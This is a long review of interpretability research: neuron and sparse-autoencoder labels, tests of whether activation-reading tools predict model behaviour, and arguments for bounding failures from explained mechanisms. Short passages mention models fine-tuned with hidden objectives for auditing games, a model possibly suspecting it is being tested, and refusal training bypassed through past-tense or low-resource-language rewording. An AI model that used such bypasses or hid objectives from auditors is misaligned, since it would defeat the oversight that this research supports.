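A label can also be accurate only for the texts that suggested it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron in the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

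Neuron 221 was not unusual, since neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents the concept the pattern suggests everywhere.

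Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. This was true of 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single dataset, but of only 7.4% in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

The same problem can affect probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect a concept from a model's internal values. A probe finds a direction that separates its training examples. If that direction tracks the concept only within those examples, the probe can score well on held-back examples from the same source and fail on a new source. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking any such direction on several datasets. That would expose many bad labels and probes, but it can't establish that one that passes will work on a kind of text missing from those datasets.

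### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, so researchers looked for better units to label. A common explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so store them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these directions. It takes the list x of a model's internal values at one point and computes

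h = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + c.

Each dᵢ is a direction, or feature, and hᵢ is its activation. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make x̂ close to x while keeping most of the activations at zero. One standard way is to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …),

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Researchers then label the features in much the same way as neurons. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku use features of a related kind.

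The features depend on the autoencoder as well as on the model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability across seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders. A seed fixes the random starting point of training, so two autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds can produce different features, even though the model's behaviour is the same. A label such as "legal language" therefore describes one feature of one autoencoder, and a researcher who trains another may find no feature that matches it. Both sets of labels could still predict well, just as different circuits can reproduce the same output. But if an autoencoder has no feature for some dangerous concept, that is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because another seed might have produced one.

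### The claim that most neurons have one main job

Several groups have recently returned to studying neurons, which don't change with the choice of autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation takes no more active neurons than autoencoder features. Cammarata makes a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata also started the 2023 labelling project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

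The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and steam engines. Someone who used the label "Titanic" to predict every activation would miss these weaker ones.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more direct evidence on prediction. The researchers had AI agents experiment on the neurons of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a switched-off neuron's activations with simulated ones recovered 73% of the recoverable damage, at least where the neuron was strongly active. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in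 a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. This last result is good evidence that the descriptions hold for some text outside the collection, but it doesn't show what else might activate the same neurons.

These labels are clearly much better than those of 2023, but random text is an easy comparison, because "Wednesday" is harder to tell apart from "Thursday" than from a recipe. The accuracy would also be less informative for rare activations. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 100, and predictions are wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. In 10,000 passages, the predictor would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 495 others, so only 16% of its flags would be right.

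In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of the Anthropic Fellows Program make a claim that is easily confused with Cammarata's but different. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still be active on unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John, so a reader could use it to predict some of the activations without knowing what the neuron does to the output.

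Even with a perfect label for every neuron, predicting an output would require working out how the active ones combine. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep for each word or word fragment so that its prediction error rises by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Most of those neurons may matter little to any particular answer. But if an answer depended on just 20 of them, and a prediction about each one had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 20 predictions would be right only about 36% of the time.

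Two critics doubt that the field is close to this kind of understanding. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Christopher Potts, a co-author of the stricter label test, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we currently understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neither remark is a test of the 90% figure, but inneratom-ai has promised one. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one of the field's original goals for interpretability was to anticipate problems in situations nobody had tried. Clean neurons would make labels easier to write and check, but the labels would still come from experiments on particular texts.

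### Finding odd behaviour and what causes it

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether reading a model's activations helps anyone predict its outputs. Its questions were built with an automated procedure called CHIVE, which starts with strange things that models already do in response to ordinary requests, whereas most earlier tests planted a known hint in the prompt.

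The procedure runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a given response shows it. An Opus agent then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model responds another 30 times, and a separate model answers the same question about each response to measure how much the edit changed the rate of the behaviour. Finally, a judge reviews how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

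In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain animation code that included a function, `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9.

The agent suspected that the names "max" and "min", which suggest the limits of a range, caused the error. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. With "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. Removing the surrounding code made little difference, and the rate was still about 73% when a comment explained what the two numbers did. These results are strong evidence about the cause of the error on this prompt, and the agent got them entirely by changing the input and running the model.

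Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, not the agent's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete. Each test question is a claim that a certain edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They keep true claims only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and false ones only if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because the agent had thought those edits worth trying.

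### Three tools that did not improve predictions

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation and a claim, and gave a probability that the claim was true. In the comparison condition it had nothing else. In the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictor chose a stretch of the conversation and asked a question about it.
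- A natural-language autoencoder turns the activation at one position in the text into a description in ordinary words. The predictor could request up to 32 positions per call.
- The sparse autoencoder returned the labels of the 15 most active features at each requested position.

The score is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and includes two other models as predictors.

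| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn this result by varying the number of calls and positions, but the change in Opus's score stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The tools still didn't help after Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving the prompts and settings for each one. Karvonen and colleagues also found no improvement when they repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and on all 4,433 Gemma claims, including those their quality filters had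 removed.

The tools did affect the predictor's yes-or-no answers, changing between 8% and 16% of them. Most changes were towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%.

The same tool can mislead a predictor in one case and help it in another. Gemma once had to look up the goals of video streamers and picked the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer. In another case, the descriptions corrected the prediction by showing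 that Gemma associated a piece of code with a particular wrong explanation wherever the code appeared.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools rarely supply the information the predictor needs most. The outputs usually mention both what the edit changes and the resulting behaviour, but not that one causes the other. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Checking every position in the conversation, instead of only those the predictor had requested, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the prediction from the conversation improved the score by only 0.001.

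This result covers tools that only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that change activations, such as patching, because they come close to running the experiment the predictor is supposed to forecast. The missing connections might be in the model's weights, or in the activations in a form that current tools can't extract. The highest possible score is also unclear, since some effects may be unpredictable without trying the edit.

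### Why the same tools can find implanted behaviour

These tools have clearly helped in auditing games. In a typical game, researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrow set of examples) to give it a secret or a hidden objective. An auditor who doesn't know what they implanted then tries to find it. In one version, the model has a secret word that it must not reveal. A successful strategy is to read which concepts are active just as the model starts its reply and pick out any that don't appear in the conversation.

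That strategy works because the secret is missing from the prompt, but in the randomNum case the cause is in the prompt. Any model reading that code would probably represent the names "max" and "min", so a tool that shows activity related to them gives the predictor almost no information about what it needs to know, which is whether those names change the answer.

Fine-tuning can also leave traces that ordinary training does not. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and find that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviour. The comparison narrows the search to what fine-tuning changed, but the search is much broader when a model has picked up a bad habit gradually, among thousands of other changes. Success in an auditing game is evidence that a tool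 can detect planted behaviour. It is unclear whether that success carries over to behaviour that nobody planted, and CHIVE gives some reason for doubt.

Supporters of natural-language autoencoders argue that the tools are most useful for suggesting hypotheses that researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published examples. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the tool pointed to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. For every combination of model and behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four examples are too few to show that the tools never suggest anything new, but simply asking a model to guess from a description worked well on all four.

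The question matters more now that researchers use these tools to investigate real incidents. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards monitoring them and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Investigators may want to know whether an unstated suspicion of being tested caused a model's behaviour, which they can't settle with a simple edit to the prompt. CHIVE covers easier questions whose answers researchers can check. If a tool fails on those, there is less reason to trust it on questions whose answers they can't check.

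### Training models to predict the effects of edits

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own conversations, asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour, and trained them on the measured answers. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen3.5-397B had investigated itself, so it wasn't learning from a more capable investigator.

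Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits they hadn't seen, doing about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation. They also improved on conversations from an automated safety-testing tool and on questions with planted hints, neither of which was in the training data. Earlier training on planted hints had mostly produced narrow improvements.

The average includes widely differing results. In one test, a user gave an opinion on a moral dilemma and the model had to predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. After training, Qwen3-8B identified 82% of the cases in which the verdict did change, with false alarms in 9% of the others. Qwen3.5-397B raised no false alarms but identified only 11% of the changes, although its probabilities ranked the cases better than its yes-or-no answers suggest.

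When models were trained to give full explanations in words, the explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the confident, specific predictions in the explanations were often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the trained models were drawing on knowledge of their own workings. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen, then repeated this with data about Llama. Both times, the two models predicted the effects of edits equally well. Other experiments have found signs of such self-knowledge, including the small advantage of models' own explanations over replacements. Here, though, another model could learn to predict the effects equally well from records of behaviour, without access to the first model's activations.

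## Forecasting behaviour on new kinds of input from a model's internals

The tools in the CHIVE experiments had to predict the effects of small edits to ordinary requests. Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input can be harder, because a model may handle them in a way that never appears on familiar ones, and circuits found on one kind of prompt often describe the model badly on another. Still, researchers have used a model's internals to make some successful forecasts about new kinds of input. *Position* (2026) argues that such forecasts are a natural test of an explanation. If researchers have found a real mechanism rather than a quirk of their dataset, they should be able to predict the model's behaviour on inputs that leave the mechanism intact but break the shortcuts that could be mistaken for it.

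### Two rules that agree on every familiar string

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. A model could label every training string correctly by using either of two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither.

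The two rules give different answers for the string "())(". The counting rule makes it true because it has two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule makes it false because its third bracket has no open bracket left to close. Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as the new inputs.

The models had one to three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, their random starting points, the order of their training data and their weight decay, a training setting that pushes a network's numbers towards zero. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 models answered "true" every time, as the counting rule requires, while 28 answered "false" at least 90% of the time, as the nesting rule requires. The rest fell in between. In the most extreme case, changing only the starting point or the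 order of the data moved the share of "false" answers by more than 90 percentage points. More tests on familiar strings could not have revealed these differences.

### What the attention patterns predicted

Each model gives its answer at the end of the string, so Li and colleagues looked at where its heads attend from there. They call a position a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In the familiar string "()))", the third and fourth positions are violations. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold t separates the two kinds of position:

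a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j).

Here a(j) is the attention paid to position j, and o(j) and c(j) count the opening and closing brackets up to that position. The opposite pattern, with more attention on every position that is not a violation, also qualifies. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

Counting alone doesn't require locating the violations, so Li and colleagues guessed that any model with a hierarchical head would apply the nesting rule to new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head did answer "false" to most of the new strings. Of the models that answered this way, 68% had a detectable hierarchical head, so the forecast missed the rest. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

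A model's depth and weight decay strongly influence which rule it learns, so a precision of 96% is less impressive than it sounds. Li and colleagues therefore compared several forecasts using the same ranking score as the CHIVE experiments, on which guessing scores 0.5. In one test, they fitted the forecasts to 150 models and tried them on the other 120. In a second test, they held out all 30 models that shared one combination of depth and weight decay.

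| Basis of the forecast | New models, settings already seen | New models, settings not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If someone has already tested models trained in the same way, the training settings predict behaviour better than the attention patterns do. The attention patterns are most useful when no such models have been tested, although they also predict less well then. They still add information when the settings are fixed, because wherever models with the same depth and weight decay learned different rules, those with hierarchical heads tended to follow the nesting rule more closely.

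Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, since in training these were always the same word. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's is "does".

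This time, the forecast was that a model would move the main clause's auxiliary if one of its early heads gave that word more than 20% of its attention in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. The forecast had a precision of 76%, a recall of 85% and a ranking score of 0.76. These figures imply that 53 models favoured the main clause's auxiliary, including 45 of the 59 with the head. Predicting this outcome for every model would have been right 67% of the time. Using the head raises that to 72%, a small improvement.

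### Patterns that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule by ablating the attention patterns in the bracket models, making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Violation-detecting heads always attend to violations, and models that had them followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as one would expect. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string ends on one, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more closely after the ablation. The presence of sign-matching heads was therefore correlated with nesting even though their attention patterns made the models follow the rule less closely.

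In the English models, ablating the predictive heads changed the average result on new sentences by less than one percentage point, so the heads predicted the rule without noticeably affecting it.

A pattern inside a model can help predict which rule the model will follow, even if the pattern plays no part in carrying out that rule. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers. An anaesthetist could use hair colour to help predict a patient's response, but dyeing the hair wouldn't change that response. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on new strings. In either case, the forecast is only as reliable as the link between the pattern and the rule, and a new way of training could weaken that link without changing how the heads look.

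The reversal also depends on which strings researchers use to classify the heads. For the comparison above, Li and colleagues classified them by their behaviour on the new strings. When they used familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. This is probably in part because heads can change type. Every new string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it never ends on a violation, and a sign-matching head should attend to positions that are not violations. But a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on the new ones. A description of such a head could be accurate for every familiar string and wrong for the new ones.

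A component's importance can change as well. Ablating the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had a large effect on new ones. Across models, the two effects correlated at just 0.24. A researcher who ablated a component on familiar inputs and saw no damage could therefore dismiss something the model relies on for other inputs. Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain backup circuits that make up for the loss on familiar strings but are unreliable on new ones.

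### A rule that never shows on familiar strings

Some of the one-layer models followed neither rule on the new strings. They output "true" if the string began with an opening bracket and "false" if it began with a closing one. This happened in 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay.

| String | Kind | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Familiar | True | True | True |
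| `()))` | Familiar | False | False | True |
| `))()` | Familiar | False | False | False |
| `())(` | New | True | False | True |
| `))((` | New | True | False | False |

On familiar strings, the first-symbol rule classifies every true string correctly but only half of the false ones, so its accuracy is about 75%. The 18 models scored at least 99% on those strings, so they cannot have been using the rule there. Li and colleagues think the rule comes from a vestigial circuit, left over from early training, that the models learned to override only on familiar strings. Many one-layer models seem to follow the first-symbol rule for a time during training. All 60 of the one-layer models trained with weight decay ended up counting. This fits the account, because weight decay tends to remove structure that a network no longer needs.

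Even a test on a new string can mislead. A first-symbol model answers "true" to "())(", as a counting model does, and "false" to "))((", as a nesting model does. Someone who tried only one of these strings would infer the wrong rule.

The attention forecast correctly implied that these models would not apply the nesting rule. But anyone who concluded that they must be counting would have mispredicted their answers on the roughly 55% of new strings that begin with a closing bracket. Li and colleagues noticed the third rule only after running the models on the new strings, when a group of models gave nearly identical answers that fitted neither expected rule.

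### Forecasts that need many models

Li and colleagues established the link between hierarchical heads and nesting by testing many models, with and without such heads, on the new strings. A developer with a single model cannot test for such a link. They could rely on the link found in other models, but it may not hold for theirs. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 shows that it weakens even between small transformers that differ only in their training settings and depth.

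Training hundreds of copies of a large language model to establish a new link between internals and behaviour would be far too expensive. It would also require examples of the new kind of input, and a developer who has those can run their own model on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may not hold for real-world models. In larger models, chance differences between training runs have less influence and individual heads tend to matter less, so this kind of analysis may have less to find.

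A population of models is easier to find when the task is to choose between existing ones. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers in this way in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. A network's internal values for all its pictures of one class, such as dogs, form a cloud of points. Using only familiar images, Chou and colleagues measured the shape of these clouds, including roughly how many dimensions of each cloud matter for telling the classes apart. They then tested how well the networks' internal values could be used to recognise new classes. Networks whose clouds had fewer of these dimensions tended to do worse.

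They tried this on 20 publicly available network designs, each with an older version and a newer one that is more accurate on familiar images. For the 14 designs whose results they list, they used the geometry to predict which version would do better on each of nine new datasets, and 92 of the 126 predictions were right (73%). Choosing the version with higher accuracy on familiar images was right only 37% of the time. However, the geometry favoured the older version for 13 of the 14 designs, and always picking the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). Nobody would have had a reason to adopt that rule in advance, but its success rate suggests that much of the method's success came from one broad difference between the older and newer versions.

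Lee and colleagues point out that a geometric argument is only as predictive as the specific quantity it uses. The best quantity to use also depends on what is new about the input. When Chou and colleagues tested networks on images of familiar classes with added noise or other damage, accuracy on familiar data was the best predictor of performance, and the link with geometry disappeared. A developer therefore needs to know what kind of change to expect before deciding which measurement to trust.

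### Checking for the usual mechanism in a single model

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model would correctly answer an unfamiliar version of a task. They worked mainly with one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their idea is that when a model solves familiar versions with a known mechanism, its answer to a new version is more likely to be right if the same mechanism produced it.

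Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks for the mechanism by transplanting one of its steps. Suppose the task is to output the name that appears only once. On familiar prompts, the model first works out whether this name came first or second, and Huang and colleagues know which internal values store that position. Take a familiar prompt in which Anna and Ben are at school and Ben gives someone a book. The model correctly answers "Anna", the first name. Now suppose that on a new prompt, with Chinese names, the model has picked the second name. Huang and colleagues copy the values that should store the position from the new run into the familiar one. If they really do store "second", the model's answer to the familiar prompt should change to "Ben". They repeat this with k familiar prompts and calculate

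score = (number of familiar prompts that give the expected answer) / k.

A high score means that the model probably used its usual mechanism on the new prompt, so its answer is probably correct. For tasks where the answer is hard to pick out from the text, a second version of the score uses the probabilities of the model's first few words or word fragments.

Value probing takes less computation and needs no transplants. Huang and colleagues train a simple classifier on familiar prompts to read the stored value, such as "first" or "second". On a new prompt, the score is the probability of the classifier's most likely reading. A 99% probability of "second" suggests a correct answer, while a split of 51% "second" and 49% "first" suggests that something has gone wrong.

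They tested both methods on five tasks, each with two changes that should not affect the right answer but lowered the model's accuracy.

| Task | First change (accuracy before and after) | Second change (accuracy before and after) |
|---|---|---|
| Output the name that appears once | Chinese names (98%, 83%) | Reworded as a question about a story (98%, 71%) |
| Say whether a price lies between two limits | Different currency symbol (96%, 91%) | Typing errors (96%, 80%) |
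| Name the country a city is in | Prompt in another language (90%, 86%) | Different worked examples (90%, 78%) |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on (65%, 60%) | Extra option stating that the answer is A (65%, 55%) |
| Pretend not to recognise Harry Potter passages | Longer passages (97%, 96%) | Reworded request (97%, 92%) |

The baselines were the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave its output, and probes trained to detect correct answers from internal values that researchers chose without knowing what they do. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average ranking score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier baselines. With Chinese names it scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the best baseline. On the longer Harry Potter passages, the model's confidence scored 0.931 and counterfactual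 simulation 0.860. Value probing was generally weaker, scoring 0.611 with Chinese names.

Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence grew as the inputs became more disruptive. In the task about cities, Huang and colleagues included two worked examples from the same country in each prompt. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and its confidence predicted errors about as well as counterfactual simulation did (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

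These results suggest that knowing which internal values produce the answer helps with prediction, whereas the bracket models showed that a pattern can be predictive without supporting the behaviour. Li and colleagues wanted to know which rule a model had learned, and a by-product of learning the rule can reveal that. But Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether one answer came from a reliable mechanism, which is easier to judge from the mechanism's own parts. Even so, they found some values in early layers that strongly influenced the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes these values correctly whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

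Counterfactual simulation is only a limited kind of forecast, because it reads the internal values that the new input produces and usually compares them with the answer the model has already given. It can flag a likely error as the input arrives, in time for a person to check the answer, but developers can't use it before release to find out which inputs will cause trouble. It also requires k extra runs for each input and a mechanism that researchers already understand. For the exam questions, they understood only how the model picks an option, not how it solves problems in law or algebra. On familiar questions, the method predicted errors slightly less well than the model's confidence did (0.785 versus 0.810).

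### Forecasting a failure before running the input

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition that comes closer to a true forecast. Entrants get a model, a maths olympiad problem that it solves correctly and a type of change, such as new side lengths for a triangle. They must predict whether the model will fail on most versions of the problem with that type of change. Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple approaches on a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, in a test where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the model's internal values at the end of the problem was 58% accurate, give or take 7.5 points, so it may have been little better than guessing. A classifier that used signs of confidence during the model's reasoning was 69% accurate, give or take 10 points.

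Researchers can make better forecasts by working out what could confuse a particular mechanism. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model's input doesn't include the page layout, so it has to track the number of characters. It combines the length of the current line with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left, then compares this with the length of the next word. Some of the attention heads involved find the start of a line by attending to the previous line break.

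Gurnee and colleagues found that in other kinds of text, these heads sometimes attend to the string "@@" instead. This string appears in records of changes to computer code, where it makes sense to start counting from somewhere other than a line break. They therefore predicted that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would draw the heads' attention and disrupt the model's line breaks, even if the line stayed the same length. They tested this on a passage where the next word, "aluminum", was too long for the line and the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79. After the insertion, the heads attended to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

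To check that the effect wasn't simply caused by inserting any nonsense, the researchers inserted 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most had only a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs were much more disruptive, and most also looked like pieces of code. Pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to reduce the probability of a line break more, as the proposed mechanism implies.

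The researchers needed only one model to make this forecast, and they specified the input and the failure in advance. The forecast would have been hard to make from studying line breaks in prose, where "@@" almost never appears. They got the clue from watching the same heads on computer code, so they had to look at a second kind of text before they could predict what would happen when the two were mixed. They learned which other pairs of characters are disruptive by inserting them and running the model.

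## Arguments for and against inferring a bound from explained cases

Gurnee and colleagues understood a mechanism well enough to predict one of its failures. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually wants to infer instead that certain failures won't happen, based on having explained many outputs and found nothing alarming. That inference depends on assumptions that people seldom write down.

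### The argument in four premises

Take an invented case. A chatbot refuses to help someone make a poison, and researchers trace the refusal to a feature that is active on harmful requests and makes a refusal more likely. They want to conclude that the chatbot will refuse every request of this kind. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The explanation is true, so this mechanism did produce this refusal.
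2. The same mechanism runs on every input in a stated class, such as all requests for help with making poison.
3. Nothing outside the mechanism changes the output on any input in the class.
4. The future inputs that the conclusion is about fall in the class.

If all four hold, the mechanism alone determines the output on those future inputs. Bounding harm also requires checking that the mechanism gives an acceptable output for every input in the class. This is easy if the mechanism always leads to a refusal, and much harder if it can lead to many different outputs.

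The argument is valid, but it does not need the premise about the explained output. If the mechanism runs on every input in the class and nothing interferes, it must also have produced the refusal that the researchers first explained. Explaining that refusal showed them which mechanism to study and gave them one piece of evidence that it runs. The rest of the support for the bound has to come from evidence about other inputs.

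The premises don't have to hold for every input. Suppose a share *a* of future inputs falls outside the class, the mechanism fails to run on a share *b*, and something else changes the output on a share *c*. The failure rate is then at most *a* + *b* + *c*. If researchers check each premise on a separate random set of 1,000 inputs and find no exceptions, each share is below 0.3% and the total is below 0.9%, with at least 85% confidence. But testing the outputs directly for failures on a single set of 1,000 random inputs, and finding none, gives a bound of 0.3% with 95% confidence. Reasoning through the mechanism therefore gives a better bound only if researchers can support some premises with more than sampling, such as a proof or a design that makes a premise true.

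### Whether the explanation is true

Researchers usually support an explanation by altering a feature and watching the output. Lee and colleagues list three results that leave it unclear whether the feature is the mechanism: altering it may change several behaviours at once, it may affect similar inputs differently, or several features may all seem to control the same behaviour.

These problems are serious for a general theory of the model, but less so for an account of one output. Researchers then have only one computation to study, and they can repeat it with as many alterations as they like. Swapping Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a test of this kind, and the explanation could have failed it. Different circuits can sometimes pass the same tests, but this affects prediction only if they predict different outputs for some input in the class. So researchers can often support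 this premise well, at least for explanations based on experiments.

### Whether the same mechanism runs elsewhere

Lee and colleagues describe a real counterpart to the refusal example. Researchers found a refusal feature using chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

Small changes to a request can also get around a model's safety training. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people did this by putting questions in the past tense or in a language with little training data. A human reader would group these requests with the ones the model refuses. Either the mechanism behind the refusals did not run on them or something else overrode it.

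Biderman and colleagues write that knowing why a model gave a certain output on a certain input is useful for product assurance and compliance, but scientifically "fundamentally limited". They would rather know why training produced the behaviour, because the answer would apply to every model that the same training process produces. They cite work showing that the variety of sentence structures in the training data determines whether a model learns a hierarchical rule or a surface shortcut. A developer who knew such facts about refusals might be able to predict which phrasings the refusal mechanism covers.

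This is a good answer in principle, but Biderman and colleagues themselves say the field is far from having such a theory. Most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at one point in training, and don't establish whether the circuit exists in a larger model or in one with a different random starting point. One study across model sizes and stages of training found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent. That supports a forecast that the next model will work in roughly the same way, but it doesn't show that the mechanism runs on every input in a class.

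### Whether anything else can change the output

This premise is a claim that something is absent, so it is the hardest to support with examples. Some of the bracket models had a first-symbol rule that never showed in their answers to familiar strings, so any number of explanations of those answers could have left it out. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

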